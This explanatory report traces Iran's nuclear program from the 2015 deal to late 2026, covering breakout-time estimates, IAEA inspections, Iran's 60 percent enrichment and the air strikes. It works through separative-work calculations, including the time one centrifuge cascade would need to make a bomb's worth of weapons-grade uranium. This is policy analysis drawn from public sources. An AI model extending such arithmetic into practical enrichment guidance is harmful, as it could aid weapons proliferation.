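US negotiators had instructions to raise breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Because they had a single target, they could trade one limit against another, allowing Iran more centrifuges if it kept less uranium. The United States had first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical article from a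 Philadelphia research institute. As the number of centrifuges rose into the thousands, only a much smaller uranium stock could keep the estimated breakout time near a year.

The target was also meant to give governments time to react, which ordinary safeguards do not guarantee. In April 2015 President Obama said that if Iran expelled the inspectors and went for a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond", according to the public radio station BTPM (2015). The aim was to make breakout unattractive rather than impossible, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*.

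### Calculating the year

Let *F*, *P* and *W* be the masses of uranium, in kilograms, in the feed, the enriched product and the waste. The shares of uranium-235 in them are *f*, *p* and *w*, written as fractions, so that 90 percent is 0.9. Since no uranium disappears, both the total mass and the mass of uranium-235 must balance:

*F = P + W*

*F·f = P·p + W·w*

Together these equations give the feed needed for a given product:

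*F = P·(p − w) ÷ (f − w)*

The effort depends on a quantity called the value function. For uranium with a share *x* of uranium-235, it is:

*V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x ÷ (1 − x))*

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm. The function is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. The separative work is the total value of the product and waste minus the value of the feed:

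*SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)*

The result is in separative work units (SWU). MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that the energy and capital an enrichment task needs are proportional to this number, which makes it useful for comparing tasks.

The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The table shows the calculation for producing this from natural uranium, with waste that is 0.3 percent uranium-235.

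| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | *V* | Mass × *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.8 | 0.9 | 1.758 | 49 |
| Waste | 6,040 | 0.003 | 5.771 | 34,856 |
| Feed | 6,067 | 0.00711 | 4.869 | 29,541 |

Adding the first two results and subtracting the third gives about 5,360 SWU.

The 2015 deal let Iran keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. By the same formula, producing that stock from natural uranium takes about 945 SWU. Iran would not have to repeat that work, so about 4,415 SWU would remain.

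The deal also let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s. If each performs 0.9 SWU a year, together they perform about 4,550:

*(5,360 − 945) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.97 years*

This is a little under 12 months, though the result depends on the assumptions. The Washington Institute put the IR-1's actual performance at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, which gives a range of about 10 to 14 months. If Iran had plenty of natural uranium, it could leave 0.4 percent uranium-235 in the waste instead of 0.3, which would require about a third more feed but take only about 10 months. On the other hand, the formula assumes that every machine starts useful work immediately, but Iran would first have to reconnect its cascades for a task it had never practiced.

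Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, an analyst's newsletter post, uses a different, rougher model and gets a similar answer. It assumes Iran first uses its centrifuges to make more reactor-grade uranium while installing about 340 extra IR-1s a month. After seven months, Iran has enough of this uranium to make one bomb once it is enriched to 90 percent, which takes nearly two more months. The time needed to reconfigure the cascades brings the total closer to a year.

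### Why both main limits were necessary

The deal needed its limits on both centrifuges and uranium. If Iran had accepted the limit of 5,060 centrifuges but kept its stock of more than 7,000 kg of low-enriched gas, it could have fed that gas straight into the final enrichment. Breakout would then have required about 1,100 SWU, assuming the waste still contained 1.5 percent uranium-235, and taken less than three months. If Iran had given up the stock but kept all 18,472 IR-1s running, breakout would have taken just over three months. A cut to 1,500 centrifuges, as the United States first proposed, would have meant about ten months even with the large stock.

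A limit on weight alone would not have given governments a year to respond, because the enrichment level mattered just as much. A 300 kg stock enriched to 20 percent would contain about 41 kg of uranium-235, more than enough for one bomb by the IAEA's figure. In theory, 5,060 centrifuges could finish enriching it in less than three weeks.

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA, 2015) is the text of the deal. Each of its main terms controlled either part of the breakout-time calculation or a route to a weapon that the calculation left out.

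| Term | What it controlled | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s enriching uranium, all at Natanz | Work per year | 10 years |
| Only small-scale tests of advanced centrifuges, without accumulating enriched uranium | Future work per machine | Mostly 10 years, with larger tests allowed after 8.5 |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent | Work already done | 15 years |
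| Enrichment up to 3.67 percent | Work stored in each kilogram | 15 years |
| No uranium at Fordow, where 1,044 IR-1s could remain | Work at a site deep underground | 15 years |
| No reprocessing, and a redesigned reactor at Arak | The plutonium route | 15 years for reprocessing |
| Daily access to Natanz on request, and monitoring of stored centrifuges | Time to detect a breakout | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | Supply of machines for a secret plant | 20 years |
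| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | Supply of uranium for a secret plant | 25 years |
| No computer models of nuclear explosives or certain other weapons-related work | Weaponization | No end date |

Most of these periods began on January 16, 2016, when the deal took effect, so the limit of 5,060 centrifuges was due to end in January 2026 and the stock limit in January 2031.

### What the inspectors added

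Inspectors checked that Iran observed the limits, using instruments that measured enrichment continuously and seals that reported electronically. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors. Inspectors could report that Iran had more uranium than the deal allowed, which is not a violation under an ordinary safeguards agreement. If Iran had declared 10,000 kg under an ordinary agreement, inspectors could have confirmed every kilogram while Iran remained less than three months from a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium. The deal's limits kept Iran about a year away, and inspections let other governments know whether Iran was observing them.

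The time gained under the deal would help only if governments could act quickly. In 1946 Bernard Baruch had wanted penalties that no country could veto. The JCPOA came close with a procedure called snapback. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the Security Council would vote on a resolution to keep sanctions lifted. A veto by any permanent member would bring the old sanctions back, so none could use its veto to protect Iran. The process would take about 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend it, so sanctions could return well within the one-year breakout time. But restored sanctions would not necessarily stop a government that had already decided to build a bomb.

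Iran observed the limits while the United States remained in the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service, which cites reports from the IAEA and other participants. However, Iran twice exceeded the separate limit on heavy water, a reactor material. That record covers less than two and a half years, so it cannot show how Iran would have behaved as the limits ended.

### The dispute over expiry

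Critics in Washington objected most to the end dates. Obama had told NPR that by years 13 to 15 advanced centrifuges could shrink breakout times "almost down to zero". John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, cited the remark as a sign of the deal's weakness. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020), a paper from a US security institute, argued that as the limits ended Iran would gain direct paths to a weapons capability and an industrial-scale enrichment program.

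Iran's confidential plan for the later years supported part of this criticism. After the Associated Press obtained it, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13, down from the six it had estimated a year earlier, before seeing the plan. By the calculation above, 3,000 advanced centrifuges performing 4 SWU each would need between four and five months, even with the stock limit still in force. The Arms Control Association had expected the limits to keep Iran's overall capacity unchanged until year 13, which is hard to reconcile with this plan. In the Belfer guide, some contributors expected a breakout time of two to three months in year 15, and others expected a few weeks.

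Under the deal, full implementation would also lead to Iran being treated like any other state without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics considered this the main defect because Iran could wait, lawfully expand its enrichment plants and reach a breakout time of weeks with sanctions already lifted. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* treated a breakout time of about four weeks as the danger point and examined when Iran could reach it without violating the deal.

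Defenders compared the deal with the likely alternative of no limits on enrichment. Iran's breakout time was already only two to three months in 2015, and without the deal Iran could have cut it to weeks or days much sooner. The Belfer guide concluded that the deal delayed this but left Iran able to expand enrichment after 15 years. Some monitoring would outlast the limits on enrichment, and the Additional Protocol could continue indefinitely if Iran's parliament ratified it.

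The deal's defenders had the better case for accepting limits that lasted 10 or 15 years, since pressure for a permanent ban had failed while Iran installed thousands of centrifuges. But the critics were right that the deal suspended Iran's latency without changing the rules that permitted it. The delay would help in the long run only if governments used it to negotiate new limits or if Iran lost interest in having a weapons option.

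### The dispute over secret plants

The one-year estimate covered only the plants and machines that inspectors knew about. FPRI warned that Iran might have undeclared centrifuges, and criticized the US government for not demanding a full account of past weapons research. The IAEA's Board closed its investigation of that research in December 2015, after Iran had answered an agreed list of questions.

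Critics also attacked the rules for inspecting suspicious sites. If Iran objected to a visit, it and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on a solution. A commission of the deal's eight participants then had seven days to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to comply. The commission needed only five votes to act, so the United States, the three European countries and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. JINSA nevertheless argued that the deal inhibited inspectors from examining suspected secret work.

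*The Deal Cuts Off Iran's Pathways to a Nuclear Weapon*, by NIAC, an Iranian American group that supported the deal, replied that 24 days would not be long enough for Iran to remove the traces of a secret enrichment plant. This was a good answer for sites that had handled uranium, since inspectors can detect particles months or years later. It was weaker for a computer laboratory or an explosives workshop, where there might be no uranium to find and Iran could remove the evidence before inspectors arrived.

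Monitoring Iran's supply chain was a better defense against a secret enrichment plant. Such a plant would need ore concentrate, a facility to turn it into gas, and centrifuges. Inspectors could monitor all ore concentrate until it reached a conversion plant, and could count the rotor tubes and bellows Iran made for its centrifuges. Iran would therefore have had to hide several steps or divert something that inspectors were tracking. The monitoring made a secret program harder but could not rule one out.

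### The machines and knowledge Iran kept

Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges but did not have to destroy most of them. It stored them at Natanz, mainly as spare parts. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, warned that Iran could reinstall them quickly, and a policy brief from the Belfer Center found that Iran could plausibly have them all running within 45 days.

Richard Nephew, a former US negotiator, defended the storage plan in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. He noted that even during its fastest expansion, Iran installed just over 5,000 centrifuges in one year and 6,000 in the next. Centrifuges can break if technicians install them carelessly, and inspectors would notice the work. He also argued that destroying the spares would have been a mistake, because Iran would then have demanded a factory to replace worn-out centrifuges, and a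 legitimate factory would make secret production harder to detect.

Breakout time depends heavily on how fast Iran could install centrifuges. If Iran added 500 IR-1s a month, about the pace of its fastest year, the calculated breakout time would fall from nearly 12 months to about eight. If it reinstalled 13,000 in 45 days, breakout would take about four months. The official estimate was therefore reasonable only if Iran could not bring the stored machines back quickly. Iran's past performance supported Nephew's view, but Iran had never tried to reinstall stored machines in an emergency.

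Nephew answered the common objection that a bomb might need less than 25 kg of uranium-235 by saying that Iran would want to be sure its first device worked. He also thought breakout with a single bomb was unlikely, because other countries would have a strong reason to attack before Iran could build more.

No limit could remove what Iranian engineers had already learned. The deal slowed their work on better centrifuges but allowed tests of several advanced models, and they could continue designing new types on computers. Strategic Simplicity later calculated that, with the improved centrifuges and faster installation Iran had achieved by 2025, the 2015 limits would give a breakout time of only four to five months. Removing every installed centrifuge and all enriched uranium would raise it to perhaps six or seven months. Both estimates assume that Iran still has enough centrifuges to install,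 which is uncertain after the attacks on its factories.

These figures support the critics' warning about knowledge, but they also count against abandoning the limits, because Iran made much of this progress after the United States left the deal. President Trump announced the withdrawal on May 8, 2018, and said US sanctions would return. The agreement recorded Iran's position that renewed sanctions would give it grounds to stop observing the limits. The critics had worried mainly about what Iran would be free to do after ten years, but Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019, the deal's fourth year.

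## 2018 to June 2025: Iran enriches to 60 percent under inspection

After the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, Iran cut its breakout time from about a year to about a week in less than four years. It did so mainly at declared plants, where inspectors counted the centrifuges and measured the uranium. By June 13, 2025, it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about nine bombs if enriched a little further. The deal prohibited nearly all of this work, but Iran's safeguards agreement did not.

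### Leaving the deal step by step

Iran kept to the deal's main limits for about a year after the US exit. On May 8, 2019, President Hassan Rouhani said Iran would begin to reduce its commitments, and in July the IAEA verified that Iran had exceeded the limits on the size and enrichment level of its uranium stock. Rouhani cited paragraph 26 of the deal, the clause on renewed sanctions. Iran also relied on paragraph 36, which let it stop meeting its commitments if a joint commission failed to resolve its complaints about the other parties.

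Governments disagreed about whether these paragraphs excused Iran. France, Germany and the United Kingdom rejected Iran's argument in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government has acknowledged that the deal's terms let Iran stop meeting its commitments once US sanctions returned. Iran says it first took its complaints through the deal's dispute procedure, as paragraph 36 required. The Research Service found no public evidence that any government took action under that procedure.

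Snapback, the deal's veto-proof way of restoring UN sanctions, did not restrain Iran in these years either. The United States tried to trigger it in August 2020, but the president of the Security Council replied that a country that had withdrawn from the deal could not. The three European governments could have triggered it and threatened to, but had not by June 2025, almost six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits. They knew about the breaches throughout, because the IAEA reported them every quarter.

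In January 2021 Iran began enriching to 20 percent. The Security Council's order to suspend enrichment had ended when the deal took effect, so the deal was the only agreement that prohibited enrichment to this level.

### From 20 to 60 percent

On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures. It had signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it could stop without breaking its safeguards agreement.

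Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to describe a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build it. The IAEA holds that Iran accepted this rule in 2003 and cannot cancel it on its own. Iran's decision to stop applying it was probably a breach of its safeguards obligations, though perhaps not a serious one by itself. When Iran withheld design information on the same grounds years earlier, the IAEA's legal adviser called the refusal "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but found it difficult to conclude that this alone amounted to noncompliance.

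Iran started enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, using advanced IR-6 centrifuges at its pilot plant at Natanz, according to *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. Iran extended this work to its underground plant at Fordow in November 2022.

Early in 2023 the IAEA reported finding uranium particles at Fordow enriched to as much as 83.7 percent. It also reported that Iran was running two cascades there in a way that did not match its declared design information. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called this undeclared change contrary to Iran's safeguards agreement. The enrichment level itself was not a breach, because the agreement sets no limit on enrichment. Iran then updated its declaration and accepted more frequent inspections, and the IAEA considered the question of the particles resolved.

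The table shows which rule each step broke and what US officials said about breakout time around that time. Where the broken rule is the deal, Iran would reply that the US exit had released it from its commitments.

| Date | Step | Rule broken | US breakout estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal; Iran stays within the main limits | None by Iran | About 12 months |
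| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the limits on its stock and enrichment level | The deal | |
| January 2021 | Iran enriches to 20 percent | The deal | |
| February 2021 | Iran ends Additional Protocol measures | The deal | Three to four months |
| February 2021 | Iran stops applying modified Code 3.1 | The deal and, according to the IAEA, safeguards obligations | |
| April 2021 | Iran enriches to 60 percent | The deal | "A few months at best" (June 2021) |
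| June 2022 | Iran has the deal's cameras and instruments removed | The deal | As little as one week (March 2022) |
| Early 2023 | IAEA reports an undeclared change to cascades at Fordow | The deal and the safeguards agreement | About 12 days (February 2023) |
| December 2024 | Iran sharply increases 60 percent production at Fordow | The deal | One or two weeks (July 2024) |
| June 2025 | Iran's 60 percent stock reaches 440.9 kg | The deal | Probably less than one week (May 2025) |

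Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, gave the estimates for 2018 and 2023 at a congressional hearing covered by Good Morning America. Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave the estimates for February 2021 (reported by the International Crisis Group, 2021), June 2021 (Rudaw) and July 2024 (Semafor). The Congressional Research Service attributes the March 2022 estimate to a State Department official. The last estimate comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025).

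Small differences between these estimates mean little, because the officials did not publish their calculations. Kahl's estimate of 12 days, for example, was longer than the State Department's from a year earlier, even though Iran had continued to expand its program.

The estimates also became less informative after 2022, because breakout time covers only the first bomb. Grossi told the Board in March 2025 that the 60 percent stock had grown from 182 kg to 275 kg in one quarter, according to Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025). The stock grew by another 166 kg by mid-June, while the breakout estimate could hardly fall further. General Erik Kurilla, the US commander for the Middle East, warned on June 10, 2025, that Iran could produce one weapon within a week and ten within three weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post. He must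 have meant the uranium for those weapons, since no official estimate put a finished weapon that close.

### The step from 60 to 90 percent

The formula for separative work shows why breakout from 60 percent is so fast. One bomb's worth is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent. If the waste still contains 20 percent uranium-235, the feed required is:

*27.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = 48.6 kg*

| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | *V* | Mass × *V* |
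|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.8 | 0.9 | 1.758 | 48.8 |
| Waste | 20.8 | 0.2 | 0.832 | 17.3 |
| Feed | 48.6 | 0.6 | 0.081 | 3.9 |

Adding the first two results and subtracting the third gives about 62 SWU. Starting from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU, so little more than 1 percent of the work remains. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed Iran to use could finish it in about five days, whereas the deal was designed to keep Iran a year away.

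Fordow's production figures indicate roughly how fast newer centrifuges could enrich uranium. From February 8 to May 16, 2025, up to 350 IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow took in 560.3 kg of uranium gas at 20 percent and produced 166.6 kg at 60 percent, according to the IAEA's quarterly report of May 31, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By the formula, that was about 5.7 SWU a day. At that rate, those centrifuges would need 11 days to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium from 60 to 90 percent. Iran was running another 870 IR-6s at Fordow on less enriched uranium, and all 1,220 together would need about three days.

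These times assume that the machines would be as efficient at the new task, and they leave out any time needed to reconnect the cascades. But the 83.7 percent particles suggest that existing cascades could already enrich uranium to nearly weapons-grade, so the US estimate of less than a week was plausible.

At 48.6 kg per bomb, Iran's stock in June 2025 was enough for nine bombs, and Fordow's IR-6s could have enriched it all further in about four weeks. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that an earlier, smaller stock of 408.6 kg was enough for ten by an IAEA measure (Norman (2025), in *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks*). The estimate of ten apparently counts all the uranium-235 in the stock, whereas the calculation here assumes some of it is left in the waste.

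Iran had raised output so quickly by feeding its centrifuges more highly enriched uranium. In December 2024 it switched the feed for two cascades at Fordow from 5 percent to 20 percent uranium, and production rose to more than 34 kg a month. Its stock of 20 percent uranium fell from 607 kg in February 2025 to 184 kg in mid-June and would have run out in less than two months. On June 12 Iran told the IAEA that it planned to make more of it.

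### Breakout within the detection goal

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of uranium enriched to 60 percent within a month. With the single pair of IR-6 cascades at Fordow, Iran could have enriched enough for a bomb in about a third of that time. The IAEA estimates that making the metal parts takes another one to three weeks, so a well-prepared state might have finished both steps before the month was over.

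Inspectors visited Fordow more often than the goal required. The IAEA's reports mention checks there on May 28 and June 10, 2025. In 2023, inspectors had also installed extra devices at Fordow and the pilot plant to monitor the enrichment level. US and IAEA officials said they were confident of detecting a breakout. They were probably right about the declared plants, but even an immediate alarm would have given governments only days to stop Iran from producing enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb.

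### What inspectors could still see

Inspectors verified every cylinder of 60 percent gas, the most dangerous part of Iran's declared stock, as Iran detached it from the process. This came to 235.5 kg at the pilot plant since April 2021 and 432.3 kg at Fordow since November 2022. They also recorded which cascades were running and what Iran was feeding into them. Before the June attacks Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 full-sized cascades, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the quarterly report of September 3. The total for all enriched uranium, 9,874.9 kg, was less exact than the 60 percent figures because inspectors could no longer measure material still inside the machines, so a small part of the total depended on Iran's estimates.

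Inspectors knew far less about the industry that supplied the plants. When Iran ended the extra monitoring in February 2021, it agreed to keep the cameras recording for a few months and to hand over the data if it returned to the deal. That June an attack damaged IAEA equipment at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, and Iran removed four cameras. In September it refused inspectors access to the workshop, despite an agreement that month on servicing the equipment. Inspectors installed replacements by the end of December. In June 2022 the IAEA's Board criticized Iran for failing to answer questions about undeclared material, and Iran had the agency remove all the equipment installed under the deal.

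As a result, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, its heavy water and its uranium ore concentrate, and expects never to recover it. Inspectors also lost the access to undeclared places that the Additional Protocol had given them. Iran barred several inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed.

Without this monitoring, inspectors were less likely to detect a covert plant, which could be very small if it started with 60 percent uranium. At Fordow's rate, one cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges could enrich enough of this uranium for a bomb in about three weeks. Those 174 machines would be less than 1 percent of the number inspectors could count, and nobody outside Iran knew how many others it had made. If Iran moved some of the 60 percent uranium to a hidden cascade, inspectors would probably notice the missing cylinders at their next check,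 but they would not know where to look. There is no public evidence that Iran had such a plant.

### Iran's account

In a note of June 3, 2025, titled *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Iran's mission to the IAEA argued that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 percent and that the IAEA fully monitored the stock. Iran had ended its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol under a law that its parliament passed after the United States left the deal and the Europeans failed to keep their commitments. The mission also said that Iran rejected nuclear weapons on religious and strategic grounds, and cited a decree by the supreme leader.

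Iran was right about the NPT, but it had little apparent civilian use for so much 60 percent uranium. In May 2025 the IAEA found 1.6 kg of it in targets that Iran had irradiated in its Tehran research reactor, compared with 408.6 kg stored as gas, ready for further enrichment.

US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran was preserving the option to build a bomb but was not building one. Their assessment as of September 2024, reproduced in USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*, described the stocks of 20 and 60 percent uranium as "far greater than needed" for their stated purposes. The agencies concluded that Iran used enrichment to gain leverage in negotiations and to deter and respond to pressure, and noted that Iranian officials had begun to publicly discuss the value of nuclear weapons after Israeli strikes in April 2024. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in May 2025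 that Iran "almost certainly is not producing nuclear weapons". It thought senior leaders had probably not decided to restart the weapons program they halted in 2003, though officials were threatening to reconsider their policy if Iran's nuclear plants were attacked.

Iran's denial that it was building a bomb is therefore consistent with the US findings, but so is the conclusion that it was hedging.

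Iran also responded to criticism by expanding its program or restricting inspections. It had the cameras removed after the Board's resolution of June 2022, and began feeding uranium into several thousand more advanced centrifuges after another in November 2024. Iran says it had just agreed to an initiative by Grossi on its highly enriched uranium when the November resolution disrupted it. The Board's criticism did not slow enrichment and gave Iran an occasion to speed it up.

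### How long would weaponization take?

Officials disagreed more about how long Iran would need to turn the uranium into a weapon. The State Department estimated in April 2022 that it would take about one year, taking into account gaps in Iran's knowledge and its fastest reasonable way to close them. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress it would take "several months". Blinken estimated in July 2024 that it would take at least a year.

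Milley did not explain his assumptions, and the officials may have meant different weapons. A crude test device takes less work to build than a warhead that fits on a missile. USIP estimated in December 2024 that building a warhead and fitting it to a missile or other delivery system would take several months to more than a year.

Some technical evidence supports the longer estimates. IAEA reports indicated that Iran had no viable weapon design or suitable detonation system. Iran may also have lacked experience making uranium metal for a bomb core. It had produced small amounts before stopping. In May 2025 inspectors found metal production equipment at Isfahan ready to operate, but Iran had not put any nuclear material into it.

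The Institute for Science and International Security was less reassured, arguing that Iran already knew how to build nuclear weapons and had only some construction tasks left, though it agreed that weaponization needed the most work. In early 2024, US intelligence stated that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, but it left this statement out of later assessments. The omission suggests that the agencies had become less sure, though it does not show that Iran had begun such work.

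By US estimates, a finished weapon was about a year away in 2022, as it had been in 2015. But Iran could now do the work in a different order. Under the deal's limits, Iran would have had to run inspected plants for most of that year to produce the uranium. By 2022 it could work on the device first, at sites where inspectors had little authority, and leave the enrichment for the last week or two. Inspectors might then see no sign of a bomb program until it was nearly finished.

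### The resolution of June 12, 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement for the first time since 2005. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany submitted the resolution, and 19 of the Board's 35 members voted for it, according to MyJoyOnline. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, DW reported.

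In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites, not on the 60 percent uranium. Grossi had concluded that Iran did not declare nuclear material and related activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA connected these three sites to a secret program that ran until the early 2000s. It believed that Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from the program at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it to an unknown location. Some uranium from metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000 was also unaccounted for.

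Iran denied all this. It said Varamin had been a site for extracting sodium sulphate and Turquzabad an industrial area with warehouses and scrap, and blamed sabotage for the uranium particles found there. It accused the IAEA of relying on forged evidence from Israel and of reopening questions the Board had closed in 2015. The IAEA found these explanations technically not credible. Iran had also weakened its case in October 2024 by withdrawing corrected accounts that had resolved a discrepancy in its uranium records.

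Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA emphasized that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes. But as with North Korea, the Board could act without proof of diversion because the IAEA could not verify that there had been none. Iran could not or would not explain the particles, so the IAEA could not rule out that some material remained outside safeguards.

The 60 percent stock appears only in the resolution's preamble, as a matter of "serious concern". The Board told Iran to explain the particles, say where the missing material and equipment were, and give inspectors information and access. It also repeated that Iran must apply modified Code 3.1. It did not ask Iran to stop enriching or to reduce its stock. Iran could have met all these demands, remedied its noncompliance, and still been less than a week from producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

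The Board also found that the case raised questions for the Security Council, but put off reporting it to the Council. The four sponsors hoped that Iran would take this "final opportunity" to cooperate. Iran instead announced the same day that it would open a new enrichment plant in a secure location and install more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. It told the IAEA that the plant would be at Isfahan and that inspectors could examine the design information there. The inspectors planned to go on June 13, but Israel attacked Iran that day and the IAEA canceled the visit.

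## June 2025 to December 2026: air strikes and uranium that inspectors cannot verify

Israel attacked Iran from June 13 to 24, 2025, and on June 22 the United States bombed three of its nuclear facilities. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running and ended inspections there. By early December 2026 the IAEA had gone almost 18 months without verifying Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a check it aims to make every month.

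### Two wars and a failed settlement

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in late August. On September 9 Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site. Iran promised a report on the bombed plants and the uranium in them.

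By then France, Germany and the United Kingdom had triggered the nuclear deal's snapback procedure, which on September 28 restored the UN sanctions and the Security Council's order to stop all enrichment. Iran, Russia and China reject the restored resolutions as invalid. On November 20 the IAEA's Board urged Iran to account for its uranium, and Iran canceled the Cairo agreement, as Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

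Iran still admitted inspectors to facilities the war had not damaged. By February 27, 2026, according to the IAEA, they had visited all 13 of these at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction. They had not entered any of the bombed facilities.

The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26, with Grossi advising on verification. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials. Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor.

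In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, says the United States violated the memorandum three weeks later and resumed its attacks (*Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Inspectors had no access to any Iranian facility that summer. By November the only one they had visited since the second war began was Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent.

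### What the strikes destroyed and what probably survived

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated June 4, lists eight declared facilities that the 2025 strikes affected: the three enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, four plants at Isfahan that processed uranium or made fuel, and an unfinished reactor at Khondab. This was a heavy loss for Iran, which had more than 20,000 centrifuges in its enrichment plants and needs a conversion plant to turn ore concentrate into new gas for centrifuges. If the strikes also wrecked the metal production equipment that inspectors saw at Isfahan in May 2025, Iran would have to replace it before it could make a bomb core. But inspectors have not been able to confirm the condition of any of these sites.

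The uranium was probably damaged less. ThePrint reported that the IAEA and Western powers believed in February 2026 that most of the stock enriched to 60 percent was intact. Iran had stored some of it in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that appears to have escaped destruction, and Grossi said in March that a significant amount was there.

Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it still has. Inspectors lost track of its centrifuge production in 2021, and some machines may never have been in the bombed plants.

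A few hundred centrifuges would be enough if the uranium survived. The table shows how long one cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, depending on the starting material. The times come from the formula for separative work and assume the centrifuges perform as Fordow's did in early 2025.

| Starting material | Iran's stock as gas, June 2025 | Work for one bomb | Time for one cascade |
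|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent uranium | 440.9 kg | 62 SWU | about 3 weeks |
| 20 percent uranium | 184.1 kg | 260 SWU | about 3 months |
| 5 percent uranium | 6,024.4 kg | 930 SWU | about 11 months |
| Natural uranium | | 5,360 SWU | about 5 years |

(The waste is assumed to contain 20, 5, 1.5 and 0.3 percent uranium-235 respectively. Some of the third stock was below 5 percent, and a real cascade might need several passes, so the longer times are probably too short.)

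If the strikes destroyed 99 percent of Iran's centrifuges, about 200 would remain. If those included a working cascade of IR-6s, Iran could still produce a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in three weeks. In six or seven months it could enrich its whole stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, enough for nine bombs. With the same cascade but no enriched uranium, Iran would need about five years to produce the first bomb's worth.

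Destroying most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent would not have been enough either, because one bomb requires about 49 kg of it. The strikes would have had to destroy nearly 90 percent of the stock to leave less than that. The next fastest source would then have been the uranium enriched to 20 percent.

### Why the IAEA cannot say where the uranium is

Inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" when they have an unbroken record of what has happened to nuclear material since they last measured it. As long as seals and cameras show that nobody has opened or moved a cylinder of uranium gas, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. After a gap in the record, they have to find the cylinder and measure it again.

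The IAEA put the stock at 440.9 kg as of June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from information Iran had provided and the plants' operating records. A year later, the agency wrote that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium.

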